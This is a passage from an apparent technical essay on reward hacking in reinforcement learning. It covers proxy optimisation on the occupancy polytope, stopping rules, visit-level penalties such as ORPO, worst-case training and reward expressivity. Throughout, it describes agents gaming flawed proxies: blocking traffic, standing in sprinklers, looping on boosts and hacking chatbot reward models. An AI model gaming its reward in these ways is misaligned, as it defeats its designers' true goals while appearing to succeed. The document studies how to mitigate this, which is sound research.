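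Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope, where some action's probability has fallen to zero and can't fall further. The path then turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. The new direction can be more than 90° from the true reward, and then the true score falls.

In a plot of the four-state example, the horizontal axis is the share of time spent in A and the vertical axis is the share spent in B. The triangle's corners are at (0, 0) for going to Off, (0.9, 0) for staying in A and (0.09, 0.81) for going on to B. The path starts at (0.2475, 0.2025), where the agent chooses every action by a fair coin toss. Steepest ascent first moves visits from Off to B without changing A's share, so the path runs straight up until it reaches the sloping side, where the agent never goes to Off. Raising the proxy further requires moving visits from A to B, so the path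 then follows that side up to the top corner.

| Point on the path | Off | A | B | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.2025 | 0.326 | 0.349 |
| Path meets the side | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.6525 | 0.776 | 0.574 |
| Proxy optimum | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.495 |

At first, the agent learns to stay on, which both the proxy and the intended reward favour. Once that yields no further gains, the agent can increase its proxy reward only through behaviour the designers rewarded by mistake.

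The true score doesn't always fall after a turn. It can fall along a face only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the face's perpendicular and the proxy. For the triangle's sloping side, these angles are 60° and 30°, so a fall is possible. But a different true reward, with 0.5 in Off, 0 in A and 1 in B, is also 60° from the proxy, on the other side, and its score rises throughout, from 0.428 to 0.653 to 0.81.

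Karwowski and colleagues also prove that along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. In the example, it halves at the turn, from 0.707 to 0.354. When the gain drops during training, the path points less directly along the proxy, so there are more ways for the true score to fall. A closer proxy, meaning one at a smaller angle to the true reward, rules out more of them.

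Other explanations of Goodhart's law rely on extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a 2025 paper, reviews results in which the outcome depends on whether the goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail, meaning that very large values are more likely. The polytope explanation doesn't need heavy tails, because once optimisation reaches a face of the polytope, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, even if both rewards are modest and bounded.

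### How often it happens

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in gridworlds, a cliff-walking task, randomly generated environments and branching trees. For each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal under the proxy. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

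That figure shows that the effect doesn't need a specially built environment. It is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because people don't make proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, and the count includes drops of any size. Drops were larger when the projected angle was larger, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in their size. Far-sighted agents had slightly larger drops, and the number of states made no significant difference. The number of actions explained less than half a percent of the variation (the correlation was −0.06), though Karwowski and colleagues describe its effect as surprisingly significant.

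### Stopping in time

If the true score rises before it falls, designers can try to stop training at the right moment. They can't see the true score, but suppose they know that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy).

The left side is the length of the projected proxy times the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the step. When the inequality holds, that angle and θ add up to more than 90°, so some true reward within θ of the proxy points against the step. When it doesn't hold, no such reward can fall. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

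In the example, the projected proxy has length 0.707, so with θ = 60° the threshold is 0.612. The gain per unit of distance is 0.707 on the first leg and 0.354 on the second. The agent therefore stops where the path meets the side, with a true score of 0.574 instead of the 0.495 it would have at the end of training. If the designers knew that the proxy was within 30° of the true reward, they could safely let training continue to the end.

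If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, the stopping rule is worst-case optimal, meaning that no other point on the path has a higher minimum score across all true rewards of equal length within θ of the proxy. The rule also prevented every drop in true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within θ. If it is further away than the designers think, they may stop too late or not at all.

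Stopping early can also forfeit true reward. If the true reward in the example were the one with 0.5 in Off and 1 in B, stopping at the side would give up an increase from 0.653 to 0.81. In the experiments, early stopping lost on average about 10% of the true reward in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in gridworlds and 44% in the cliff task. The losses varied widely. In random environments the median loss was about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early gained reward. The rule makes most sense where a fall in the true score would be much worse than a missed improvement.

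At the stopping point, designers could learn more about the true reward instead of ending training. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that obtains a better proxy whenever the rule would stop training, and prove that it reaches the true optimum if the proxies become accurate enough. At the side of the triangle, designers would need to learn only whether A or B is better. I think this is the most useful application of the rule, because it shows when more feedback is worth collecting.

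Another option is to search all policies, not just those on one path, for the one with the best worst-case score. Karwowski and colleagues show that every local optimum of this problem on the polytope is also a global optimum. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains agents against a worst-case reward, using estimated occupancies.

### Does the picture fit real training?

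When Karwowski and colleagues presented their work on the Alignment Forum, a commenter citing Turner's dissertation objected that one of the post's geometric claims is false if one counts only visits to states. They replied that they count state-action pairs, which determine the policy as long as it visits every state, and agreed that state visits alone would not be enough. In the four-state example, alternating between A and B produces the same state visits as moving from A to B with probability 10% at each step and then staying in B, so state visits can't distinguish the two policies.

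The triangle is still enough to compute scores when rewards depend only on the state, so the rise and fall in the example are real. But the angle between the proxy and the true reward depends on the choice of coordinates. It is about 53° when measured over state-action pairs, instead of 60°. A bound on the angle, and the stopping rule that uses it, are therefore meaningful only if we specify how visits are counted.

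Milosevic and Scherf show that standard training methods such as PPO approximate mirror descent on the polytope, rather than following steepest ascent exactly. Each update maximises the estimated improvement minus a penalty for changing the policy's action probabilities, so the path depends on both the reward and how the algorithm measures that change.

The true score can still rise and then fall despite such differences. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments used two kinds of policy, one of which, called Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value under the proxy. In the four-state example, the true score of these policies climbs from 0.349 to about 0.67 as optimisation pressure increases, then falls to 0.495, a larger drop than steepest ascent produces. Neural networks are a harder case, because an update that improves behaviour in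 one state can change it in many others. The experiments used environments small enough to solve almost exactly, so they don't show how closely the training of a large network follows this pattern.

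## Does keeping an agent's visits close to a trusted policy's prevent reward hacking?

Early stopping limits how long an agent trains on a flawed proxy. Designers can also limit how far the agent moves from a base policy they already trust, such as a human driver's behaviour or an existing controller. They train the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the base policy. Unlike a limit on visits to harmful states, this doesn't require anyone to list those states. Chatbot developers already use a penalty that compares the actions the two policies would choose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that it should instead compare how often the policies visit each state.

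### A proxy that works for familiar behaviour

Designers often choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea by defining a correlated proxy as one whose reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true score than the base policy.

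This definition lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong about anything the base policy never does. It also covers rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's visits is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance there, then ρ is at least 1 − ε.

The rewards from the last section fit the definition. The proxy gives 0.5 in A and 1 in B, while the true reward gives 1 in A and 0.5 in B. Suppose the base policy goes to A, crosses to B with probability 1/396 at each step, and then stays there. It spends 0.1 of its time in Start, 0.88 in A and 0.02 in B. The rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, but ρ is 0.79, mainly because both are higher in A than in Start. Optimising the proxy sends the agent to B and lowers its true score from 0.89 to 0.495, which counts as reward hacking.

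Whether optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. If the base policy chose every action by a fair coin toss, ρ would be 0.67, and optimising the proxy would raise the true score from 0.349 to 0.495. That would not be hacking, even if the true score had been higher partway through training.

The correlation also depends on rewards that cannot affect behaviour, such as Start's. If Start had a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1, it would have the same rewards as A. B would then be the only visited state with different rewards, and ρ would drop from 0.79 to −1. The projected angle avoids this problem because it ignores Start's reward.

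### A bound on the loss of true reward

Let x be the new policy's occupancy measure and b the base policy's. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (x − b)² / b, summed over all state-action pairs.

Its square root is a distance between two points of the occupancy polytope, with directions stretched most along the pairs that the base policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that if the new policy visits only pairs that the base policy also visits, then

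(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1−ρ²) χ²) ].

The gains are the new policy's scores minus the base policy's, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward over the base policy's visits. The square-root term bounds how misleading the proxy gain could be. It grows as the new policy's visits move away from the base policy's, and it is zero when ρ is 1.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − ρ² over those visits. Because the remainder has mean 0 under the base policy, its average under the new policy is the sum of (x − b) times the remainder. Each term in this sum is the product of √b times the remainder and (x − b)/√b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that an inner product never exceeds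 the product of the two vectors' lengths, the sum is at most √(1−ρ²) × √χ². Therefore, ρ times the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus this amount.

When rewards depend only on the state, the theorem also holds for state visits. In the example, χ² is 31.9, almost entirely because visits to B rise from 0.02 to 0.81. The proxy gain is 2.34 standard deviations, and the square-root term is 3.46. By the theorem, the true score can therefore fall by at most 1.41 standard deviations, or 0.43, and it falls by 0.395.

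Rescaling the right-hand side gives a training objective:

maximise proxy score − λ √χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1−ρ²).

The base policy has zero gain and zero divergence, so the best policy under this objective has a bound of at least zero. If ρ is right, that policy's true score is therefore at least as high as the base policy's, but it may be no higher. In the example, the best policy under the objective is the base policy itself, and the bound would guarantee that going on to B was an improvement only if ρ exceeded 0.91. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any ρ between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy beats the base policy under both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero.

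The factor 1/ρ seems to suggest that a worse proxy promises larger gains. In fact, the largest gain that the bound can guarantee is (1 − √(1−ρ²))/ρ times √χ². This multiplier is about ρ/2 for weak proxies and rises to 1 for perfect ones. (The main text of the paper describes the bound as decreasing in ρ, which is the wrong way round.)

This penalty can also make hacking appear suddenly as λ falls. When the agent shifts visits from A to B, the proxy gain and √χ² both grow in proportion to the size of the shift, so the agent does best to shift no visits if λ is above 0.070 and all of them if λ is below it. The theorem gives λ = 0.103 here, so if a designer set λ a third too low, the agent would hack the proxy by moving all of A's visits to B.

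### Small changes in action, large changes in visits

The usual penalty for chatbots is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and base policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the new policy visits. In the example, the two policies differ only in whether they cross at A. The new policy makes that decision once, with a weight of 0.09, so the action-level divergence is 0.09 × ln 396, or 0.54. It then spends 0.81 of its time in B, which adds nothing to the divergence because the base policy would also stay in B once there. The KL divergence between the two policies' state visits is larger, at 2.8.

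The KL divergence between state-action visits equals the divergence between state visits plus the action-level divergence, here 2.79 + 0.54 = 3.33. An action-level penalty therefore leaves out the divergence between state visits, which reflects where the agent ends up.

The omission matters more for patient agents. With γ = 0.99 and a base policy that still spends 0.02 of its time in B, the action-level divergence of going on to B falls to 0.08, while the KL divergence between state visits rises to 3.8. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same effect to prove that action-level penalties can't give a guarantee like the one in Theorem 5.1. In their construction, the base policy leaves a certain state with probability 1−γ at each step, and the new policy leaves with twice that probability. For γ near 1, this barely changes the action probabilities, but it moves about a third of the visits from that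 state to one that is better under the proxy and worse under the true reward. For any measure of the difference in actions and any scaling of the penalty, there is a γ for which the penalty is too small.

That proof depends on the penalty being fixed before γ. Designers who know γ could divide the action-level KL divergence by 1−γ, and the result would never be smaller than the KL divergence between visits (5.4 against 3.3 in the example). But this would also make the penalty ten times as large for changes in action that don't affect where the agent goes. A penalty based on visits can be strict about outcomes without being equally strict about harmless choices.

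Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer χ² to KL because it penalizes behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily. If the base policy spent 0.0002 of its time in B instead of 0.02, the logarithm in KL's term for B would rise from 3.7 to 8.3, while B's contribution to χ² would rise a hundredfold.

### Estimating the divergence during training

A realistic simulator has too many states for anyone to tabulate visits. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the ratio x/b with a second neural network called a discriminator. Each round has four steps:

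1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the state-action pairs that each one visits.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy a pair came from. The best possible discriminator outputs log(x/b).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of x/b − 1 over the current policy's visits.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (x/b) from the proxy reward of each pair, and update the policy with PPO.

The adjustment in step 4 is λ times the rate at which √χ² grows with extra visits to that pair. For an agent that goes on to B in the four-state example, x/b is 40.5 in B and 0.1 in A. With the theorem's recommended λ, the adjusted reward is 0.26 in B and 0.498 in A, so the next update moves the agent back towards A. The ratios then change, so the algorithm must recompute the adjustment.

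### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on five tasks in which optimising the proxy alone leads to hacking. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and a car controlled by the agent learns to stop forever on a highway on-ramp. The cars behind it cannot merge, so traffic on the highway moves faster. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the agent lets glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political downsides of some decisions. In a gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. In the fifth task, a small chatbot is trained on a weak reward model, and a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

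The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
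| Proxy, state-action visit KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | Same as action-level |
| Proxy, state-action visit χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as action-level |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not run |

Comparing visits rather than actions helped most in glucose control. Slightly smaller insulin doses are a minor change at each step, but over time they greatly change the patient's condition. The action-level penalties did no better than the base policy there, while the visit-level χ² penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In traffic the advantage was small, with the visit-level χ² penalty closing 84% of the gap and the action-level one closing 73%. In the pandemic simulator, the visit-level χ² penalty closed only 11%. Comparing visits to states alone did better there (−10.68 with χ² and −10.24 with KL), but in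 traffic the state-only χ² penalty barely improved on the base policy.

These results are for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward couldn't do this, and the choice matters. In traffic, the visit-level χ² penalty scored −1.15 at its best weight and −54.35 at a quarter of that weight. With glucose, five times the best weight gave −113.3, which is worse than the base policy. A stronger penalty should bring the agent closer to the base policy, so this failure probably comes from the training or the estimated divergence. The theorem would also recommend the best glucose weight only if ρ were 0.98. The experiments therefore support visit-level penalties as a practical method more than they support the theorem's formula for the weight.

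### Why language models are a special case

The chatbot column has no separate visit-level results because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent there. Training draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one response, and the episode ends. The model can't influence which prompts it gets, so the ratio of visits to a prompt and response is just the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that response. The choice between χ² and KL still matters. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained chatbots' responses with the base policy's, the chatbots trained with χ² won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. Those trained with KL had a similar median, 51.5%, but in one run the chatbot hacked the reward and won only 12%.

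One can also treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. The state is then all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence between visits equals the discounted sum of the action-level divergences, without the factor 1−γ.

They expect the two penalties to diverge once developers train language models over several turns or with tools. For KL, this depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the entire transcript, including tool outputs and users' replies, each state still has only one possible history. Given the model's words, those outputs and replies are equally likely under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio of visits and the two penalties remain equal. To make the penalties differ, designers would have to group transcripts by their effects, such as which files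 the agent has deleted or how much money it has spent. The penalty on visits could then ignore wording and apply only to differences in outcome.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

ORPO trains on one proxy and subtracts a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng instead consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is ρ on the base policy's visits, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for the worst reward exactly, which gives the objective

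maximise ρP − √(1−ρ²) √(χ² − P²),

where P is the proxy gain in standard deviations. A reward with the required correlation consists of ρ times the proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with it. The worst such reward points the uncorrelated part against whatever change in visits the proxy does not account for, and √(χ² − P²) is the size of that change.

In the four-state example, the max-min method gives a bound of −1.30 standard deviations for going on to B, compared with −1.41 from Theorem 5.1. The −1.30 is exactly the true loss, because the base policy visits only three states, so only two rewards have the right mean, spread and correlation, and the true reward is the worse of the two. The max-min method can choose a different policy from ORPO. But the two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, those for which P exceeds √(1−ρ²) × √χ², so the max-min method cannot guarantee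 an improvement where Theorem 5.1 doesn't.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that ORPO's discriminator got too few updates per round to estimate the ratios well. As a result, trained policies still visited some pairs that the base policy never did. They added a version of ORPO with a fully trained discriminator, which raised training time for the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37. Their mean true rewards were as follows, with glucose in thousands:

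| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, fully trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | Not needed |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |

Max-min had a higher true reward than ORPO in two tasks and a lower one in three. Its advantage is in the worst case, which it optimises. Under the worst correlated reward in the glucose task, the max-min policy scored −1.7 standard deviations and ORPO scored −255. In traffic, they scored −268 and about −51,000. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did better than plain max-min in traffic (−675) and in the pandemic simulator (−9.90). It also shows which features the worst reward relies on, so designers can see where the proxy is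 most vulnerable.

These worst-case figures are all negative, whereas the base policy scores zero by construction. The worst-case figures are also negative for all nine values of ρ that the researchers tried in each of the four tasks other than the chatbot. So none of those max-min policies was guaranteed to beat the base policy, even though some did.

In 23 of the 36 combinations of task and assumed correlation ρ, the max-min policy's true reward was below the base policy's, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. These included every task at ρ = 0.1, the most cautious setting. In theory, assuming too low a correlation is safe, because the exact optimum would still do at least as well as the base policy. The failures at ρ = 0.1 therefore probably come from imperfect training or poor estimates of the visits, not from too much trust in the proxy. Liu, Sun and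 Zheng suggest that designers who don't know the correlation start with a moderate value of ρ, or estimate it by obtaining true rewards for a sample of the base policy's visits.

### When the wanted policy is unfamiliar too

A divergence measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy, but not whether the move was an improvement. Suppose the true reward in the four-state example is 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 0 in Off, and the proxy differs only in giving 1.2 in Off. The base policy spends 0.86 of its time in A and 0.02 in each of B and Off. Going on to B is now the desired behaviour, and going to Off is the hack. With the √χ² penalty, going to B scores higher than the base policy only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.067, and higher than going to Off only if λ is above 0.35, so no single weight meets both conditions.

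Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this happens in four gridworlds, with ten runs in each. In each run, they compared three policies: a frozen one trained where the hack was impossible, a hacking one trained on the proxy, and a wanted one trained on the true reward. With the frozen policy as the base, they checked whether any λ above zero ranked the wanted policy above the other two. They derived the policies from learned action values in two ways: "soft", which makes better actions exponentially more likely, and "greedy", which takes the best action except for 5% random exploration. The table shows the share of runs in which a suitable λ existed.

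| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, a suitable weight existed in 42 of 160 cases, but in none of the Rocks and Diamonds cases. There, the true reward favours collecting diamonds, but the agent can flip a switch that makes rocks worth ten times as much as diamonds under the proxy.

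The test is strict because it considers only three policies. Some policy between the frozen and wanted ones might still improve on the frozen one without hacking, and a strong enough penalty would at least keep the agent near the frozen policy. So visit-level penalties may still prevent hacking, but the result shows that a penalty strong enough to do so often rules out the best behaviour as well.

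The choice of base policy may explain why Laidlaw and colleagues did so well in their own tomato gridworld. They trained their base policy on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so it already visited nearly every state a good policy would. Designers who don't have the true reward can't make a base policy this way.

If the base policy never visits a state, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, and Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply, however good the state is. Even rare visits can make the theorem apply. In the example with the first base policy, suppose that the proxy and true rewards are both 10 in Off. The base policy never goes there, so the penalty rules it out. Now let the base policy go to Off in one run out of 90, taking that time from A, so that it spends 0.01 of its time in Off. These visits are enough to show that the two rewards match in Off, and ρ is 0.98. The theorem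 then guarantees that always going to Off raises the true score by at least 6.7, and the actual gain is 8.0. A base policy that explores a little can therefore support much larger improvements, but only if exploration is safe and someone can tell whether the proxy is accurate in the states it reaches.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no base policy. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both copies using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, although training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks. The method also needs initial data that contain no hacking, so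 designers have to trust those data instead of a policy. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to collect the same boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If an agent's initial data had taught it to value boosts, the method would not reject the experiences that led to this behaviour.

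## Which goals can be written in terms of visit distributions, and which cannot?

A penalty for moving away from a base policy's visits depends only on visits, but no fixed table of rewards can replace it. The same was true of a limit on visits. Many other goals score the visit distribution as a whole, with a curved function instead of a weighted sum. Allowing such functions greatly widens the range of goals that can be written in terms of visits. But a visit distribution averages over all of a policy's runs and all the steps in each run, so policies that differ in ways that matter for safety can have the same distribution.

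### Goals that no fixed reward expresses

Suppose an agent has no task yet and should explore its environment by visiting every state about equally often. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) formalises this goal as maximising the entropy of the visit distribution, −Σ d(s) ln d(s), which is highest when all states have equal visits. In the four-state example, Start always gets 0.1, so the most even spread gives 0.3 to each of Off, A and B. One policy that achieves this goes from Start to Off with probability 1/3 and to A otherwise, moves from A to B with probability 1/9 per step, and then stays in B. Its entropy is 1.31 nats. The best deterministic policy, which alternates between A and B, has an entropy of 0.95 nats.

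As with the limit on visits, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies as this goal, because no deterministic policy here spreads its visits evenly. Any reward that makes the even spread optimal also makes it optimal to go to Off every time, to stay in A forever, or to go on to B and stay.

Imitation is another such goal. The agent tries to minimise the distance between its own visit distribution and a demonstrator's. If the demonstrator spends 0.7 of its time in A and 0.2 in B, the agent again has to match a point between the corners of the polytope.

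*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* groups these problems as convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises a convex function f of its occupancy measure. (Maximising entropy counts, because negative entropy is convex.) Every local minimum of a convex function on a polytope is also a global minimum, so these problems remain tractable. Some related goals fall outside the class, such as training several policies to be as different as possible, so that an observer could infer from the visited states which policy was running. This goal requires maximising a convex function, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Minimising the same measure of difference between an agent and an expert is a convex MDP, and gives a well-known imitation method.

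### A reward that changes during learning

Close to any given point, a smooth curved function is almost linear, so it acts like a reward there. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm uses this fact in every round:

1. Estimate the visits of the current mixture of policies.
2. Set each state's reward to the slope of the objective at those visits.
3. Find the best policy for that reward with any standard method.
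4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight.

For entropy, the slope is −ln d(s) minus a constant, so rarely visited states give more reward. If the mixture spends 0.6 of its time in Off, 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B, the rewards are about 0.5, 1.6 and 2.3, ignoring the constant, and the next policy goes on to B. Once all three states have 0.3, their rewards are equal and no new policy improves the mixture.

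The same steps work for imitation. Suppose the agent's first policy is to always stay in A, which puts 0.9 of its visits there. If the objective is the squared distance to the demonstrator's visits, the reward is proportional to the demonstrator's visits minus the agent's. This difference is −0.2 in A and 0.2 in B, so the best response is a second policy that goes on to B and stays there. A mixture that follows the second policy in 24.7% of runs and the first in the rest matches the demonstrator's visits exactly.

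Hazan and colleagues prove that for smooth objectives, the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because its slope is infinite at a state with no visits. They therefore optimise a smoothed version, for which their guarantee does depend on the number of states. With four states and a shortfall of at most 0.1 nats, the worst-case bound is about 790,000 rounds, although one can solve this problem by hand.

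*Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* turns the idea into a game. A convex function is, at each point, equal to the highest of its tangent planes, so

min f(x) = min over x of max over λ of [ λ·x − f*(λ) ],

where λ is a plane's slope and f*(λ) fixes its height. One player chooses the costs λ and the other chooses a policy. For any fixed λ, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. If both players learn well enough, the average of the policies' visits after K rounds is within a constant multiple of 1/√K of the optimum.

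So reward is enough for these goals only if it keeps changing. Even the right final reward would leave the agent indifferent between good and bad policies, as the right penalty per visit did for a limit on visits. The guarantee also covers only the average of all the policies, not the last one. For functions that aren't convex, the game still gives upper and lower bounds on the best score.

Milosevic and Scherf argue that methods such as PPO need little adaptation to curved objectives, because they already improve the policy in small local steps. The designer only has to recompute the reward from the objective's current slope. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action under an optimal policy, is harder to adapt because it relies on Bellman's optimality equation, which doesn't describe the best policy for a curved objective.

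Recent work on exploration aims to train one policy that covers the environment, without needing the mixture. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) minimise Σ d(s)², the chance that two independent draws from the visit distribution give the same state. In the four-state example, this is 0.28 for the even spread and 0.42 for alternating. The agent estimates its visits from a learned model, whose predictions are close to zero for unfamiliar actions. This makes the sum small, so coverage looks excellent when it may not be. Pratticò and colleagues therefore redirect these predictions to an imaginary absorbing state with its own penalty. In a test where the agent learned only from its latest data, it steadily expanded its coverage with this state but kept oscillating around the first few rooms without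 it.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, reward each action for how widely the agent's visits will spread from then on. In the four-state example, the agent would never go to Off under this objective, because its future visits from there are all to one state, whereas under Hazan and colleagues' objective it goes there in a third of runs.

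### Testing whether a reward exists

A designer would usually prefer an ordinary reward when one can express the goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of finite runs. It finds tasks of each kind that no reward on states and actions can express.

A variant of one of their examples has two rooms, each with a left and a right button. A coin toss puts the agent in one of them, and the acceptable policies are the two that press different buttons in the two rooms. If both policies are optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each room, so pressing left in both rooms is optimal too. The four policies are the corners of a square, with the acceptable ones diagonally opposite. Because the two diagonals share a midpoint, no linear score can be higher at both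 acceptable corners than at both of the other corners.

The four-state example doesn't have this problem if rewards can depend on actions. Its polytope is a tetrahedron, and a suitable reward can give the four corners any four scores. But no reward, in this example or any other, can separate policies that differ only in states they never reach.

Abel and colleagues' test for acceptable policies is itself a linear program. Planning takes a reward and solves for visits, while this test takes visits and solves for a reward. It first computes the visits of every acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then looks for a reward r and a margin ε that

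maximise ε

subject to equal scores for all acceptable policies, and a score at least ε lower for each of the others.

If the largest margin is positive, r expresses the task; otherwise, no reward does. The test takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the reward may take values only from a fixed, finite set.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and more tasks were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. More tasks were expressible when acceptable policies didn't have to score equally. In the two-room example, no reward can make pressing right twice the only suboptimal policy, but a reward of 1 for each left press gives the other three policies higher scores. Abel and colleagues also prove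 that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even when each possible environment has one.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers only deterministic policies and leaves open how well an agent learns from the rewards the paper finds. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds more inexpressible tasks, including some that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what the agent could do as well as what it does.

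### Equal visits, different behaviour

Functions of visits have limits of their own. The limit of 0.2 on visits to B left several equally good policies in the four-state example, all with 0.7 of their time in A and 0.2 in B. Three of them are:

- **Gradual crossing.** In A, the agent crosses to B with probability 3.2% per step, and then stays in B.
- **Short trips.** In A, the agent crosses with probability 31.7% per step, and always comes straight back.
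- **One coin flip.** On reaching A, the agent commits to B for good with probability 24.7%, and otherwise stays in A forever.

| | Gradual crossing | Short trips | One coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to A and B | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
| Occupancy of crossing from A to B | 0.022 | 0.222 | 0.022 |
| Occupancy of crossing from B to A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Runs that never enter B | 0% | 0% | 75.3% |
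| Runs that end in B for good | 100% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Standard deviation, across runs, of the share of time in B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The short trips, the gradual crossing and the coin flip all produce the same state visits. Counting state-action pairs distinguishes the short trips from the other two, but the gradual crossing and the coin flip still have identical occupancy measures. Discounted visits combine how many runs enter B with how soon they enter it.

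Such pairs exist because, for any policy, even one that uses its whole history, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove this in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. Hazan and colleagues credit the discounted case to Puterman's 1994 textbook, and Laroche and colleagues extend it to infinite state spaces and to problems without discounting, under a mild condition on the visits. In the finite case, history-based policies also satisfy the flow constraints, so dividing each state-action occupancy by the state's total occupancy gives the matching Markov policy. For the coin flip, this gives a 0.022/0.7 = 3.2% probability of crossing from A, which is gradual crossing.

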